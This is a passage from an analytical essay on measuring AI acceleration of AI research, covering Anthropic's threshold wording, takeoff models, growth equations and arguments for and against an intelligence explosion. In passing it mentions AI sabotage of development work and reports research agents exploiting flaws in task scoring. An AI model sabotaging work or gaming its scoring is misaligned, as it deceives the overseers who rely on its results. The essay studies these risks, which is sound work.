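Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling, and the policy says it must also be "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable" to the automation of research or engineering. Its April wording, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, contrasts automation with more staff, more compute and "general productivity". Davidson's warning sign similarly requires that the faster pace be "plausibly due to AI".

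"Plausible" is a low standard. If a company's analysts see one chance in three that AI is the main cause, that is surely plausible, so the clause is satisfied, although it would fail a test of "more likely than not". To show that the threshold has not been met, the company needs good evidence that something else was responsible. Putting the burden of proof on the company is sensible for a warning, since it holds nearly all the evidence and gains from delay.

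However, the low standard applies only to the cause. Anthropic must still "observe or expect" the doubling itself, and one of the two comparisons is with the pace it would expect without AI. Judging that progress is twice that fast already involves estimating AI's contribution. Read literally, the policy therefore requires a best estimate of AI's effect in its first condition and only a plausible one in its second. The low standard would matter more if the first condition compared progress only with the past.

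"Substantially" is also vague, and AI's share depends on how one calculates it. The company in the first example gains 14 points a year more than its 2018 to 2024 average. Without AI, it would now gain 8 points a year less, which makes AI's share 57%. Giving the same 1.5x help to the company at its old pace would have added only 5 points, or 36%. Both calculations are valid, but they differ because AI adds more at a company with more staff and chips. The first counts that extra gain as due to AI, and the second counts it as due to the added staff and chips.

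A similar problem arises when a company buys more compute because of AI. Suppose AI triples researchers' effective output and the company triples its experiment compute to keep up. With Greenblatt's weights, research runs three times as fast, but AI labour alone would have made it only 1.8 times as fast. AI's contribution therefore exceeds 2x only if the compute purchase counts as an effect of AI. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for such purchases cuts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's estimate of about 80% to less than half. Anthropic's wording contrasts compute with automation, which favours the smaller figure. Yet if the company would not have bought the chips without AI, the purchase is part of the same feedback loop, and a warning about that loop should count it.

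### Evidence about the cause

Investigators can start by checking for causes of the speedup other than AI. Anterola and colleagues suggest looking for a break in the trend of training or experiment compute. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR reviewed Anthropic's training compute and staffing data, and that its researchers are confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. That leaves experiment compute, the input in Tadepalli's argument.

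Anterola and colleagues would also check whether scores on tests of AI research skill are rising unusually fast. These scores can show that models could have helped with research, but not that they did. To find out whether they did, Davidson recommends randomised trials and staff surveys, mainly so that outsiders can check a judgment he expects to be "pretty obvious" inside the company. Surveys have been less useful than he hoped. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

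Another approach is to trace how particular advances were made. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it had identified and concluded that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Such interviews are useful evidence, but they probably miss indirect help. For example, an AI that wrote the code for fifty failed experiments would have sped up the search, but it would not appear in an account of how the successful idea was developed.

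As Anterola and colleagues point out, a model cannot have helped produce its own improvement over its predecessor, so investigators should look at the models that researchers were using beforehand. The cause of a speedup can also change while the speedup continues. Lorica notes that METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025 than they do now. A company that ruled out AI as the cause when the acceleration began would have to check again a few months later.

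Judgments about whether Anthropic's own threshold has been met can differ widely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but called it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in an amended share filing on 10 November that it had now met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two documents are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. But a forecast is even harder for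 outsiders to check, because it requires predicting both the actual pace and the pace without AI.

### The case for ignoring the cause

Anterola and colleagues suggest instead acting on the rate of progress even when nobody can establish its cause. Faster progress brings forward the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and job losses whether it comes from AI systems doing research or from a new data centre, and defenders have the same few months to prepare either way. This approach would also avoid having to judge how much of the speedup is due to AI, which is the judgment that is hardest to check and easiest for a company to distort.

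The case for keeping attribution in the threshold is that the cause of a speedup helps predict what happens next. A speedup from a large purchase of chips ends unless the company keeps buying at the faster rate, whereas a speedup from AI doing research can lead to further speedups. Anthropic's clause has this purpose, since its April wording refers to whether a continued trend "could lead to even greater acceleration". The cause also affects which safeguards make sense. Searching development logs for sabotage by AI is much more useful when AI does the development. Without attribution, the threshold might have been crossed in 2024 because of reasoning models, which people devised.

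Davidson's proposal takes account of both arguments. A company whose software progress has doubled in pace would pause at least temporarily, then work out whether AI was the cause and whether the pace was likely to fall back. He adds that many of the protective measures may be needed even if AI was not responsible. This order is better than Anthropic's, which requires the company to judge the cause before the threshold counts as met. Under Davidson's rule, unresolved disagreement about the cause prolongs the pause, so the company has a reason to collect good evidence and settle the question quickly.

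## What 1.5x, 3x and 10x mean in models of AI takeoff

Takeoff models estimate how far the feedback loop between better AI and faster research would go. Most measure algorithmic speedup, which has to reach roughly 3x before AI models improve twice as fast overall. The biggest difference between takeoff models is in the role of a 3x speedup. In some, it lasts a few months on the way to much higher speeds, while in others it is close to the maximum.

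### AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* relies on an AI R&D progress multiplier, which *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines as how much faster a company makes algorithmic progress than it would without any AI from after 2024. The comparison excludes large increases in compute.

For each of the forecast's four milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people alone would need to reach the next one and how much AI at that level would speed up the work. They then simulated the calendar time, letting the speedup rise gradually between milestones.

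| Milestone | Multiplier | Date in the scenario | Time people alone would need to reach the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | March 2027 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | August 2027 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250x | November 2027 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000x | December 2027 | |

A superhuman coder is an AI that does the work of an AI company's best programmer 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 copies of it per human researcher on 5% of its compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that with a superhuman coder, writing code would become about 100 times faster but research as a whole only 5 times faster, because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and discuss the results.

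In the scenario, the leading company reaches 1.5x in early 2026 and 3x in January 2027. It passes 10x between the March and August milestones, in about late May if the multiplier grows at a constant percentage rate. A warning at 1.5x would come nearly two years before superintelligence, one at 3x eleven months before, and one at 10x about six months before.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. Its multiplier has held up well so far. It was forecast to rise from 1.5x to 3x during 2026, and Cotra puts Anthropic's algorithmic speedup at 2x to 3x. But this evidence comes from one company, and Salvaggio points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that Anthropic commissioned the METR assessment behind it. The more important prediction, a superhuman coder in March 2027, is still unresolved.

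### The AI Futures Model

The same group replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model on 31 December 2025. The new model calculates the speedup from coding labour, compute for experiments, and "research taste" (skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments), whereas the earlier forecast assigned a multiplier to each milestone by judgment. It projects when AI will automate all coding, how soon after that AI's research taste will match the best human researcher's, and what happens once people no longer contribute.

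In the last stage, extra coding labour helps less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. AI keeps getting better at choosing experiments, but good experiments also get harder to find. If this skill improves quickly enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. If it doesn't, progress slows until the company gets more chips. The simulations produce both outcomes. After adjusting for factors the model leaves out, Lifland put the chance of superintelligence at 30% within a year of fully automated coding and 60% within three years.

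The new model moved the median date for full automation of coding from 2027 or 2028 to about 2032, mostly because it treats AI's help with research differently, including smaller speedups while people still do part of the work. Kwa's simplified version, summarised in METR's *Notes*, has eight parameters and puts 99% automation of AI research at about 2032 too.

If partial automation helps little, as the AI Futures Model assumes, a company that reaches 3x probably has AI that can do nearly all of its coding. A 3x speedup is therefore a later and more serious stage in that model than in *AI 2027*. Anthropic's speedup in 2026 fits *AI 2027* better, so either full automation of coding is closer than the AI Futures Model projected, or partial automation speeds up research more than the model assumed.

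*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR pilot from August 2025 in which experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. That threefold speedup is in overall model progress, and is equivalent to an algorithmic speedup of about 5x. Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast by October 2026, so both forecasts now look low.

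### The growth equation

Eth and Davidson take a more mathematical approach in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They weigh the feedback loop against the growing difficulty of finding improvements, using an equation common in the economics of innovation:

growth rate of software = *c* × *E*^λ × *A*^−β

Here *A* is the quality of the software, *E* is research input and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research input speeds up progress. It is below 1 if, for example, researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research input when the pace of progress holds steady.

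While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The equation becomes

growth rate of software = constant × *A*^(λ−β)

Each doubling of software now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). This factor is above 1 exactly when *r* is above 1, so progress accelerates in that case.

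Chan and colleagues average the estimates for three subfields of AI and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling makes progress 31% faster. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. With these numbers, the equation implies that reaching a speedup of *m* takes about 19 × (1 − 1/*m*) months. Compared with its pace when full automation began, progress is 1.5 times as fast after 6 months, 3 times after 13 and 10 times after 17. The step from 3x to 10x takes only about four months. At 19 months the formula gives infinite speed, which physical limits would rule out.

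If λ is 0.8 and β is 1, then *r* is 0.8, and each doubling of software cuts the growth rate by 13%. A company that jumped to 3x when it automated its research would be back at 1.5x after five more doublings. If it kept buying chips fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, it could stay at 3x. So 3x is a peak or a plateau when *r* is below 1, whereas the speedup keeps rising past 3x when *r* is above 1.

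The evidence for an *r* above 1 is weak. Chan and colleagues take their figures from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). The central estimates are all above 1, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one as far as 0.38. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting authors of published papers, a rough proxy. The data also come from years when compute was growing quickly, and some improvements, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), help much more at large scale. A company with a fixed supply of chips might therefore have a lower *r*. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, so the true value could be higher.

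### How large the initial jump is

Chan and colleagues' calculation starts at the present pace, as if full automation brought no immediate speedup. Davidson's later simulation for Forethought includes an initial jump in the pace of progress. It assumes that 30 AI systems replace each researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the labour. The range for the jump is 2x to 32x, with a median of 8x, which implies about an 85% chance that it exceeds 3x and a 42% chance that it exceeds 10x.

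After the jump, the feedback in Davidson's simulation is much weaker than in Chan and colleagues' calculation. Its median *r* is 1.2, not far from their average of 1.4, but each doubling of software makes progress only 3.5% faster, compared with 31% in their calculation. Ten doublings would raise 8x to about 11x in the simulation, but would multiply the pace by 15 in the calculation. The results differ this much because *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but the size of λ − β determines how quickly. Davidson's simulation gives extra labour less weight, since experiments also need compute and a large workforce duplicates effort.

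Overall, the simulation gives about a 60% chance that software alone will produce at least three years of AI progress in one year. Because it assumes that software has supplied half of past progress, this requires an average algorithmic speedup of at least 6x for that year. The chance of ten years of progress in one year, which requires a 20x speedup, is about 20%. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an older forecast, predicted that automated research would produce roughly a 10x speedup, with a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

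These figures would be too high if weaker AI had found the easy improvements before full automation. In that case, the company might pass 3x gradually while people were still doing much of the research. That would give more warning than a sudden jump, but leave less speedup for later.

Training time also limits very high speedups. At 10x in Chan and colleagues' calculation, software doubles every two weeks, while a large training run can take three months. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time for each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero, though growth can be faster than exponential without this. Companies might shorten the loop by repeatedly updating an existing model or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how much either would shorten it.

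### When the acceleration sustains itself

AI doesn't have to automate all research before progress can accelerate without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, and their condition for it multiplies three quantities:

*r* × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithms) > 1

Each response is a proportional change. Multiplying the responses together gives the strength of the feedback loop. If that strength is below 1, the loop can raise the pace but cannot keep accelerating it on its own.

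Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the loop's strength. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score. They put *r* at about 1, so achieving the next tripling in the same time takes about three times the research effort. Each point therefore has to add about 15% to research effort for the loop to sustain itself.

The actual figure has been lower than 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. At 15% a point, research effort would have grown about ninefold, but Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI, or about 9% a point. Even 9% is probably too high, since Cunningham and colleagues think staff overestimated the gain, and faster researchers don't speed up the parts of research that depend on compute.

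However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If the gain had been 1.5x after the first ten points and 4x after all sixteen, each of the last six points would have added 18%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is probably rising, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are likely approaching the threshold. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a METR note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

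A loop that cannot sustain itself can still produce a large speedup. If its strength is 0.5, an improvement in algorithms leads to half as much further improvement, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of twice the original. If staff and chips keep growing at their usual rates, a loop of strength *f* eventually makes algorithmic progress 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. A lasting speedup of 1.5x needs a strength of one-third, 3x needs two-thirds and 10x needs nine-tenths. The 9% estimate corresponds to a strength of just under 0.6 and a speedup of about 2.3x. That speedup is close to Cotra's range for Anthropic, although the formula leaves out faster spending on chips and describes a pace that takes time to reach.

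A company could therefore pass 3x without a self-sustaining acceleration, or have one at 1.5x if its newest AI had suddenly become much more useful for research. Better models also bring in sales revenue that pays for more chips. This second loop could keep progress accelerating even when the software loop is too weak to do so alone, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it already obvious at individual companies.

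### Tasks that AI cannot speed up

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the maximum speedup of a process when only part of it gets faster. If AI makes two-thirds of research instantaneous and leaves the rest unchanged, research takes a third of the time, a speedup of 3x. By the same calculation, AI must speed up at least one-third of the work to reach 1.5x and nine-tenths to reach 10x. In practice the shares must be larger, since no task becomes instantaneous.

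On this reasoning, making coding 100 times faster would produce the 5x research speedup in *AI 2027* only if coding had taken up about 80% of researchers' time. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid this strict limit partly by letting the company change what it works on. For instance, if code is no longer scarce, a team can concentrate its chips on the most promising projects.

Another reply is that the limit disappears once AI can do every task. An AI that matches people at the remaining work but does it 30 times as fast would remove the bottleneck. This reply works for AI that is competent at everything, but earlier AI may be unable to do some tasks, and thousands of fast copies that choose experiments badly may add little. Amdahl's law is therefore a good reason to doubt a 10x speedup only while automation is partial. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hardest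 to automate.

A similar limit applies within the algorithms. If AI improves only one of two steps that a model needs, the other soon accounts for nearly all the computing time. Some steps also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time and then slows.

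*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks only the apples within its reach. A company that deployed such an agent might reach a 3x research speedup for several months while it worked through a backlog of easy improvements, and then slow down. A stronger agent could make harder improvements, so the company might avoid the slowdown if one arrived before the backlog ran out.

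### Whether research runs out of chips

A moderate shortage of compute for experiments could cap the speedup above 3x but below 10x. If labour and compute are weighted equally, the elasticity of substitution between them must exceed 0.37 for a 1.5x speedup to be possible, 0.61 for 3x and 0.77 for 10x.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives two conflicting estimates of this elasticity, both based on data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The estimates differ in whether they assume that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues report that if experiments must grow in proportion, the available data imply that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training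 runs by the same factor.

Forethought answers that more efficient algorithms have historically let researchers run experiments faster, which helps if small experiments remain informative. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI may get better at this. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that algorithmic progress has brought larger gains at large scales than at small ones. In the extreme case they describe, better algorithms stop improving capability once they outrun the compute available for training. A company could then show a large algorithmic speedup while its models improved little.

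Data is a further constraint. AI can easily generate coding problems and check the answers, but biology may need slow physical experiments. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow the acceleration without stopping it. Research on AI is probably among the least affected fields, because an agent can make a change and quickly measure the result.

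### Naam's case against an intelligence explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop from AI helping to improve AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects progress to remain very fast by the standards of other technologies. His chart of the loop's strength uses the model from Cunningham and colleagues, whose own rough estimate implies that less than a doubling would be enough.

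Naam's estimate corresponds to a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would support a lasting speedup of only about 1.1x to 1.25x. With Cunningham and colleagues' other inputs, it would mean that the 16-point gain in capability had multiplied research effort by about 1.3 to 1.6, rather than by four. That could be right, since staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and even a true fourfold researcher uplift might only double research effort.

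One of Naam's points, as summarised in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), is that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. This counts against a 10x speedup soon, but a speedup of 1.5x or even 3x doesn't require AI to complete long projects alone.

Naam's second point is that each gain in capability should produce a smaller speedup than the last. Cunningham and colleagues think the opposite has been happening, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Both could be right at different times. Returns may rise with the first models that can complete useful research tasks, then fall with later models as compute runs short.

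Smith also argues that faster progress will need exponentially more money and compute. He cites an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more. The growth equation predicts this when ideas get harder to find. But the equation also allows AI to supply the extra research effort, so the rising cost doesn't settle whether there will be an intelligence explosion. Garicano and Imas themselves conclude that it makes one less likely.

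Later evidence has weakened Naam's last point, that there was no sign of acceleration, more than his others. He published in September 2026, and METR's report on Anthropic appeared in November. Smith cautions that METR relied on private data and on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Even so, a doubling in the pace of progress in whole models, mostly due to AI, is hard to reconcile with a loop that supports only a 1.25x speedup. Naam could answer that Anthropic's acceleration is temporary, or that faster chip purchases explain more of it than METR thinks.

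Smith also describes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from very weak to extremely strong within a few years. In both fields, AI can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. The comparison is persuasive for making code faster or training small models more efficiently, but weaker for ideas that only a costly training run can test.

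### What each number signifies

| Model or argument | 1.5x | 3x | 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Useful assistants, early 2026 | Two months before a superhuman coder, January 2027 | Between superhuman coder and superhuman researcher, about May 2027 |
| AI Futures Model | Partial automation of coding | AI probably close to automating all coding | Depends on research taste and experiment compute |
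| Chan and colleagues, *r* of about 1.4 | 6 months after full automation | 13 months after | 17 months after |
| Davidson's simulation | Passed by the time of full automation | 85% chance that the initial jump exceeds it | 42% chance that the initial jump exceeds it |
| Growth equation, *r* below 1 | A speed the company may fall back to | A peak, or a plateau if chips keep growing | Possible only after a very large jump |
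| Cunningham and colleagues' loop | Lasting if the strength is 0.33 | Lasting if the strength is 0.67 | Lasting if the strength is 0.9 |
| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up at least 33% of the work | At least 67% | At least 90% |
| Compute ceiling, equal weights | Elasticity above 0.37 | Above 0.61 | Above 0.77 |
| Naam's estimate of the loop | More than the loop can sustain | A temporary spurt, or much faster growth in chips and staff | Out of reach without a breakthrough |

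In nearly all of these models, research can speed up 1.5x while people still do most of it, so reaching 1.5x is little evidence of which model is right. A lasting 10x speedup generally requires AI to do almost all of the work and research to progress without a matching increase in chips. A company that reached 10x would have disproved most of the sceptical arguments, but in *AI 2027* it would also be only about six months from superintelligence.

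At 3x, AI has taken over a large part of research, but we can't tell from the speedup alone whether the pace will rise, hold or fall. If it rises as in the faster models, 10x follows only about four months later in Chan and colleagues' calculation and about five months later in *AI 2027*. An alarm at 1.5x would come 11 months before 10x in the first and 16 months before in the second, but it would also go off in many cases where progress never reaches 3x.

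## Whether small speedups differ from those of earlier tools

An alarm at 1.5x faces an objection from history, because earlier tools have helped researchers about that much:

1. Compilers, high-level programming languages, graphics processors, open-source machine learning libraries and automated tuning of training settings each made research faster.
2. None of them set off runaway progress.
3. A 1.5x speedup from AI is about the same size as those gains.
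4. So a 1.5x speedup from AI is no sign of runaway progress to come.

The historical claim is correct, but the comparison of sizes holds only for some baselines. The conclusion goes too far, because a 1.5x speedup is little evidence for or against a runaway. It is more useful to know whether the speedup is growing and which parts of research it affects.

### How much earlier tools helped

Programming languages have the best-documented gains. Early programmers wrote in assembly language, which specifies each machine instruction, and later moved to high-level languages such as Fortran, in which one statement replaces many instructions. No Fluff Just Stuff's *Silver Bullets* (2008) quotes the computer scientist Frederick Brooks, who wrote that most observers credit high-level languages with "at least a factor of five in productivity". The *Notes and References* to his book *The Mythical Man-Month*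 cite a lower figure from E. A. Nelson's cost-estimation handbook, a threefold gain with wide variation. They also cite W. M. Taliaffero's finding that programmers wrote about 2,400 statements a year in assembly language, Fortran or Cobol, which would mean that the gain came from each statement doing more.

These gains are in programming, which is only part of research. If programming takes half of a project's time, tripling its speed makes the whole project 1.5 times as fast, and a fivefold gain makes it about 1.7 times as fast. If experiments take half of the time, a graphics processor that runs them ten times as fast makes the project about 1.8 times as fast. Good measurements of how much libraries and automated tuning sped up whole projects are hard to find, but a tool that makes research 1.5 times as fast would not be unprecedented.

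### The historical trend already includes those tools

Most published thresholds compare today's pace with that of a past period when researchers already had compilers, graphics processors and machine learning libraries. Those tools contributed to the past pace, so a 1.5x speedup is in addition to their help. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Seven years at 1.5 times that pace would have cut it about 18,500-fold.

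The trend may also have stayed level only because researchers kept getting new tools. If ideas getting harder to find would slow research by 5% a year, a new tool that makes research 1.5 times as fast would offset about eight years of this slowdown, and the trend would show no speedup.

The objection is stronger against a threshold that compares researchers with and without AI. A researcher uplift of 1.5x is about what Fortran may have given a project that was half programming. Kwa estimates that coding agents alone have already given Anthropic's researchers more than 2x, so a 1.5x threshold would have been crossed some time ago. Making whole models improve 1.5 times as fast is much harder, and takes a researcher uplift of about 4x with α and *s* at 0.5. That is comparable to the gain from high-level languages, but it applies to everything researchers do, not just programming.

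### Why the earlier gains stopped

Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, divided programming into essential work, which is devising the concepts that make up a program, and accidental work, which is expressing them in a form that a machine can run. He argued that most of the big gains had come from removing artificial barriers, and that no single development promised a tenfold improvement within a decade. His later chapter *"No Silver Bullet" Refined* lists awkward machine languages, long waits for results and severe shortages of memory among these barriers. Once a tool has removed such a barrier, a better version of the tool can add little.

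Time-sharing let programmers work with a computer interactively instead of submitting jobs in batches, but its benefits had a limit of this kind. According to *No Silver Bullet* (2022), a summary of Brooks's essay of the same name, faster responses bring no further benefit once the computer responds within about 100 milliseconds, because people don't notice a shorter delay.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that even a compiler that optimises its own code gets faster only once. He compares this to buying a single bond and never reinvesting the interest.

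*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar point about most new technologies, which at best multiply researchers' productivity once. It says AI could turn out the same way, but that AI's work on software is about equally likely to make progress accelerate. One reason AI could be different is that it can take over some of the essential work as well as the accidental work.

### Chip design was already a feedback loop

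Some earlier tools also helped to improve themselves. Engineers design chips with software that runs on chips, so each faster generation helps them to design the next. A commenter on *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress* points out that people who expect gradual progress accept that AI will improve itself and regard this as normal for a new technology. The post lists cases where machine learning was already helping to improve the hardware it runs on. In 2021 Google used it to optimise its AI chips, and in 2022 neural networks running on NVIDIA's graphics processors helped to design more efficient ones.

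Better chips helped engineers design the next ones, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of improving them, so the feedback loop didn't produce runaway progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses this balance as a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

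reproduction number = χ × *a* / σ

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further gains get harder to make. As with Cunningham and colleagues' loop strength, improvements build on themselves only if the number is above 1.

This formula doesn't include the general productivity of research, so in Burtsev's model a better compiler could make all research 1.5 times as fast without bringing a runaway any closer. Burtsev's simulations, which use illustrative inputs, show that fast progress and a self-amplifying loop can each occur without the other. In one of them, the reproduction number stays below 1 throughout, yet AI's help still cuts the time to reach artificial general intelligence from 24 years to about 21. A loop whose reproduction number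 has only just passed 1 grows so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary progress.

The length of the development cycle also matters because, however fast research becomes, a gain can multiply by the reproduction number only about once per cycle. With a reproduction number of 2, a gain would grow fourfold a year if a cycle took six months, but only about 1.3-fold a year if a cycle took three years, as it might for chips. The slow history of chip design therefore offers only limited reassurance that software gains would also grow slowly.

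### Whether AI's gain keeps growing

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends finding out which research tasks AI improves, how this affects the whole research process, and whether later systems help more with the same tasks. A gain from a feedback loop should grow with each new model instead of levelling off, as a one-off gain from a tool should.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that coding models sped up his company by 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. He raised his estimate to between 20% and 30% in a Bloomberg interview published that June, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He called this a "total factor" gain, by which he presumably meant a gain in the company's overall productivity with the same staff and chips.

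Amodei's figures are rough and don't quite agree, and he has a product to sell. In the Bloomberg interview, he put the gain a year earlier at 10% to 15%, well above the 5% he had given for August 2025. His February figures imply that the gain had at least tripled in six months, while his later ones imply that it had roughly doubled in a year. In both accounts, the gain was still rising quickly.

A gain can also rise because people use the same tool more, as when more programmers learned Fortran. Heavier use probably explains part of the gain here. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A company could separate the effect of heavier use from that of a better model by keeping usage the same and changing only the model. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point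 higher than Opus 4.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Comparing research done with each would show whether a point adds the 15% required for a self-sustaining loop. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to run a randomised trial to measure how much extra capability adds to productivity.

Anthropic already gives each new model the same test, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. These results are strong evidence that newer models increase the speedup, at least on tasks with a fixed goal and a quick way to check the result.

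Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, objected to Amodei that if coding models made research much faster, the company with the best one should build a lasting lead, yet the leading companies keep overtaking one another. Amodei answered that a 5% gain had been too small to matter, that the advantage was now gradually growing, and that some competitors were using Anthropic's models too. In Burtsev's model, if improvements spread between companies, the industry as a whole can have a self-amplifying loop even when no company has one alone. This could also explain the lack of a runaway leader, which is therefore only weak evidence against a loop.

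### Whether the gain reaches all of research

A compiler speeds up one kind of work, but for AI-driven research progress to become self-sustaining, AI has to help with whatever is holding research back. AI already helps more broadly than a compiler does. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that improved data preparation, model architectures and learning algorithms, three central parts of AI development.

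Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², a system that rewrites a research agent's own code. Each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. The best version matched or beat a strong human-engineered agent, and the improvements carried over to kinds of tasks that the system had never encountered. On a separate set of tasks, the rate at which the agents exploited flaws in the scoring fell from 55% to 32%, although the system had not aimed for this. AIDE² is closer to a real feedback loop than Yudkowsky's compiler, but rewriting an agent's code is a much smaller step than training a better model.

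*The Reality of Recursive Improvement* offers a less dramatic interpretation of the breadth of AI's help, in which many specialised tools each automate routine tasks and make new tasks practical. If that is right, the breadth could come from many one-off gains that happen to arrive together. AI's help also has important gaps. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally outperform people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but rarely succeed at complex debugging.

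AI would differ most clearly from earlier tools if it could choose experiments. Automated tuning did this only within a range of settings a person had specified. To test whether AI can do more, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

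Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The test also favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the person's choice could have been better, so it is more useful for comparing models with each other than with people.

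Anthropic also let a group of Claude agents run a whole project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

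By mid-2026, AI could often choose the next experiment, but people still chose most of the goals. Anthropic acknowledges a large gap in this kind of judgment but argues that progress could still compound, because most advances come from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it.

Even without compounding, Amdahl's law would allow a speedup of up to 20x if people were needed only to set the direction and that made up 5% of the work. AI that never learned to choose good problems could therefore easily pass 1.5x, and its speedup at that level would look the same as the start of a self-sustaining loop.

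## Triggering on the level of the speedup or on its growth

A single measurement of 1.5x cannot show whether a company's speedup has levelled off or is on its way to 10x. A trigger can use any of three quantities:

- The level, *m*, is the speedup multiple today.
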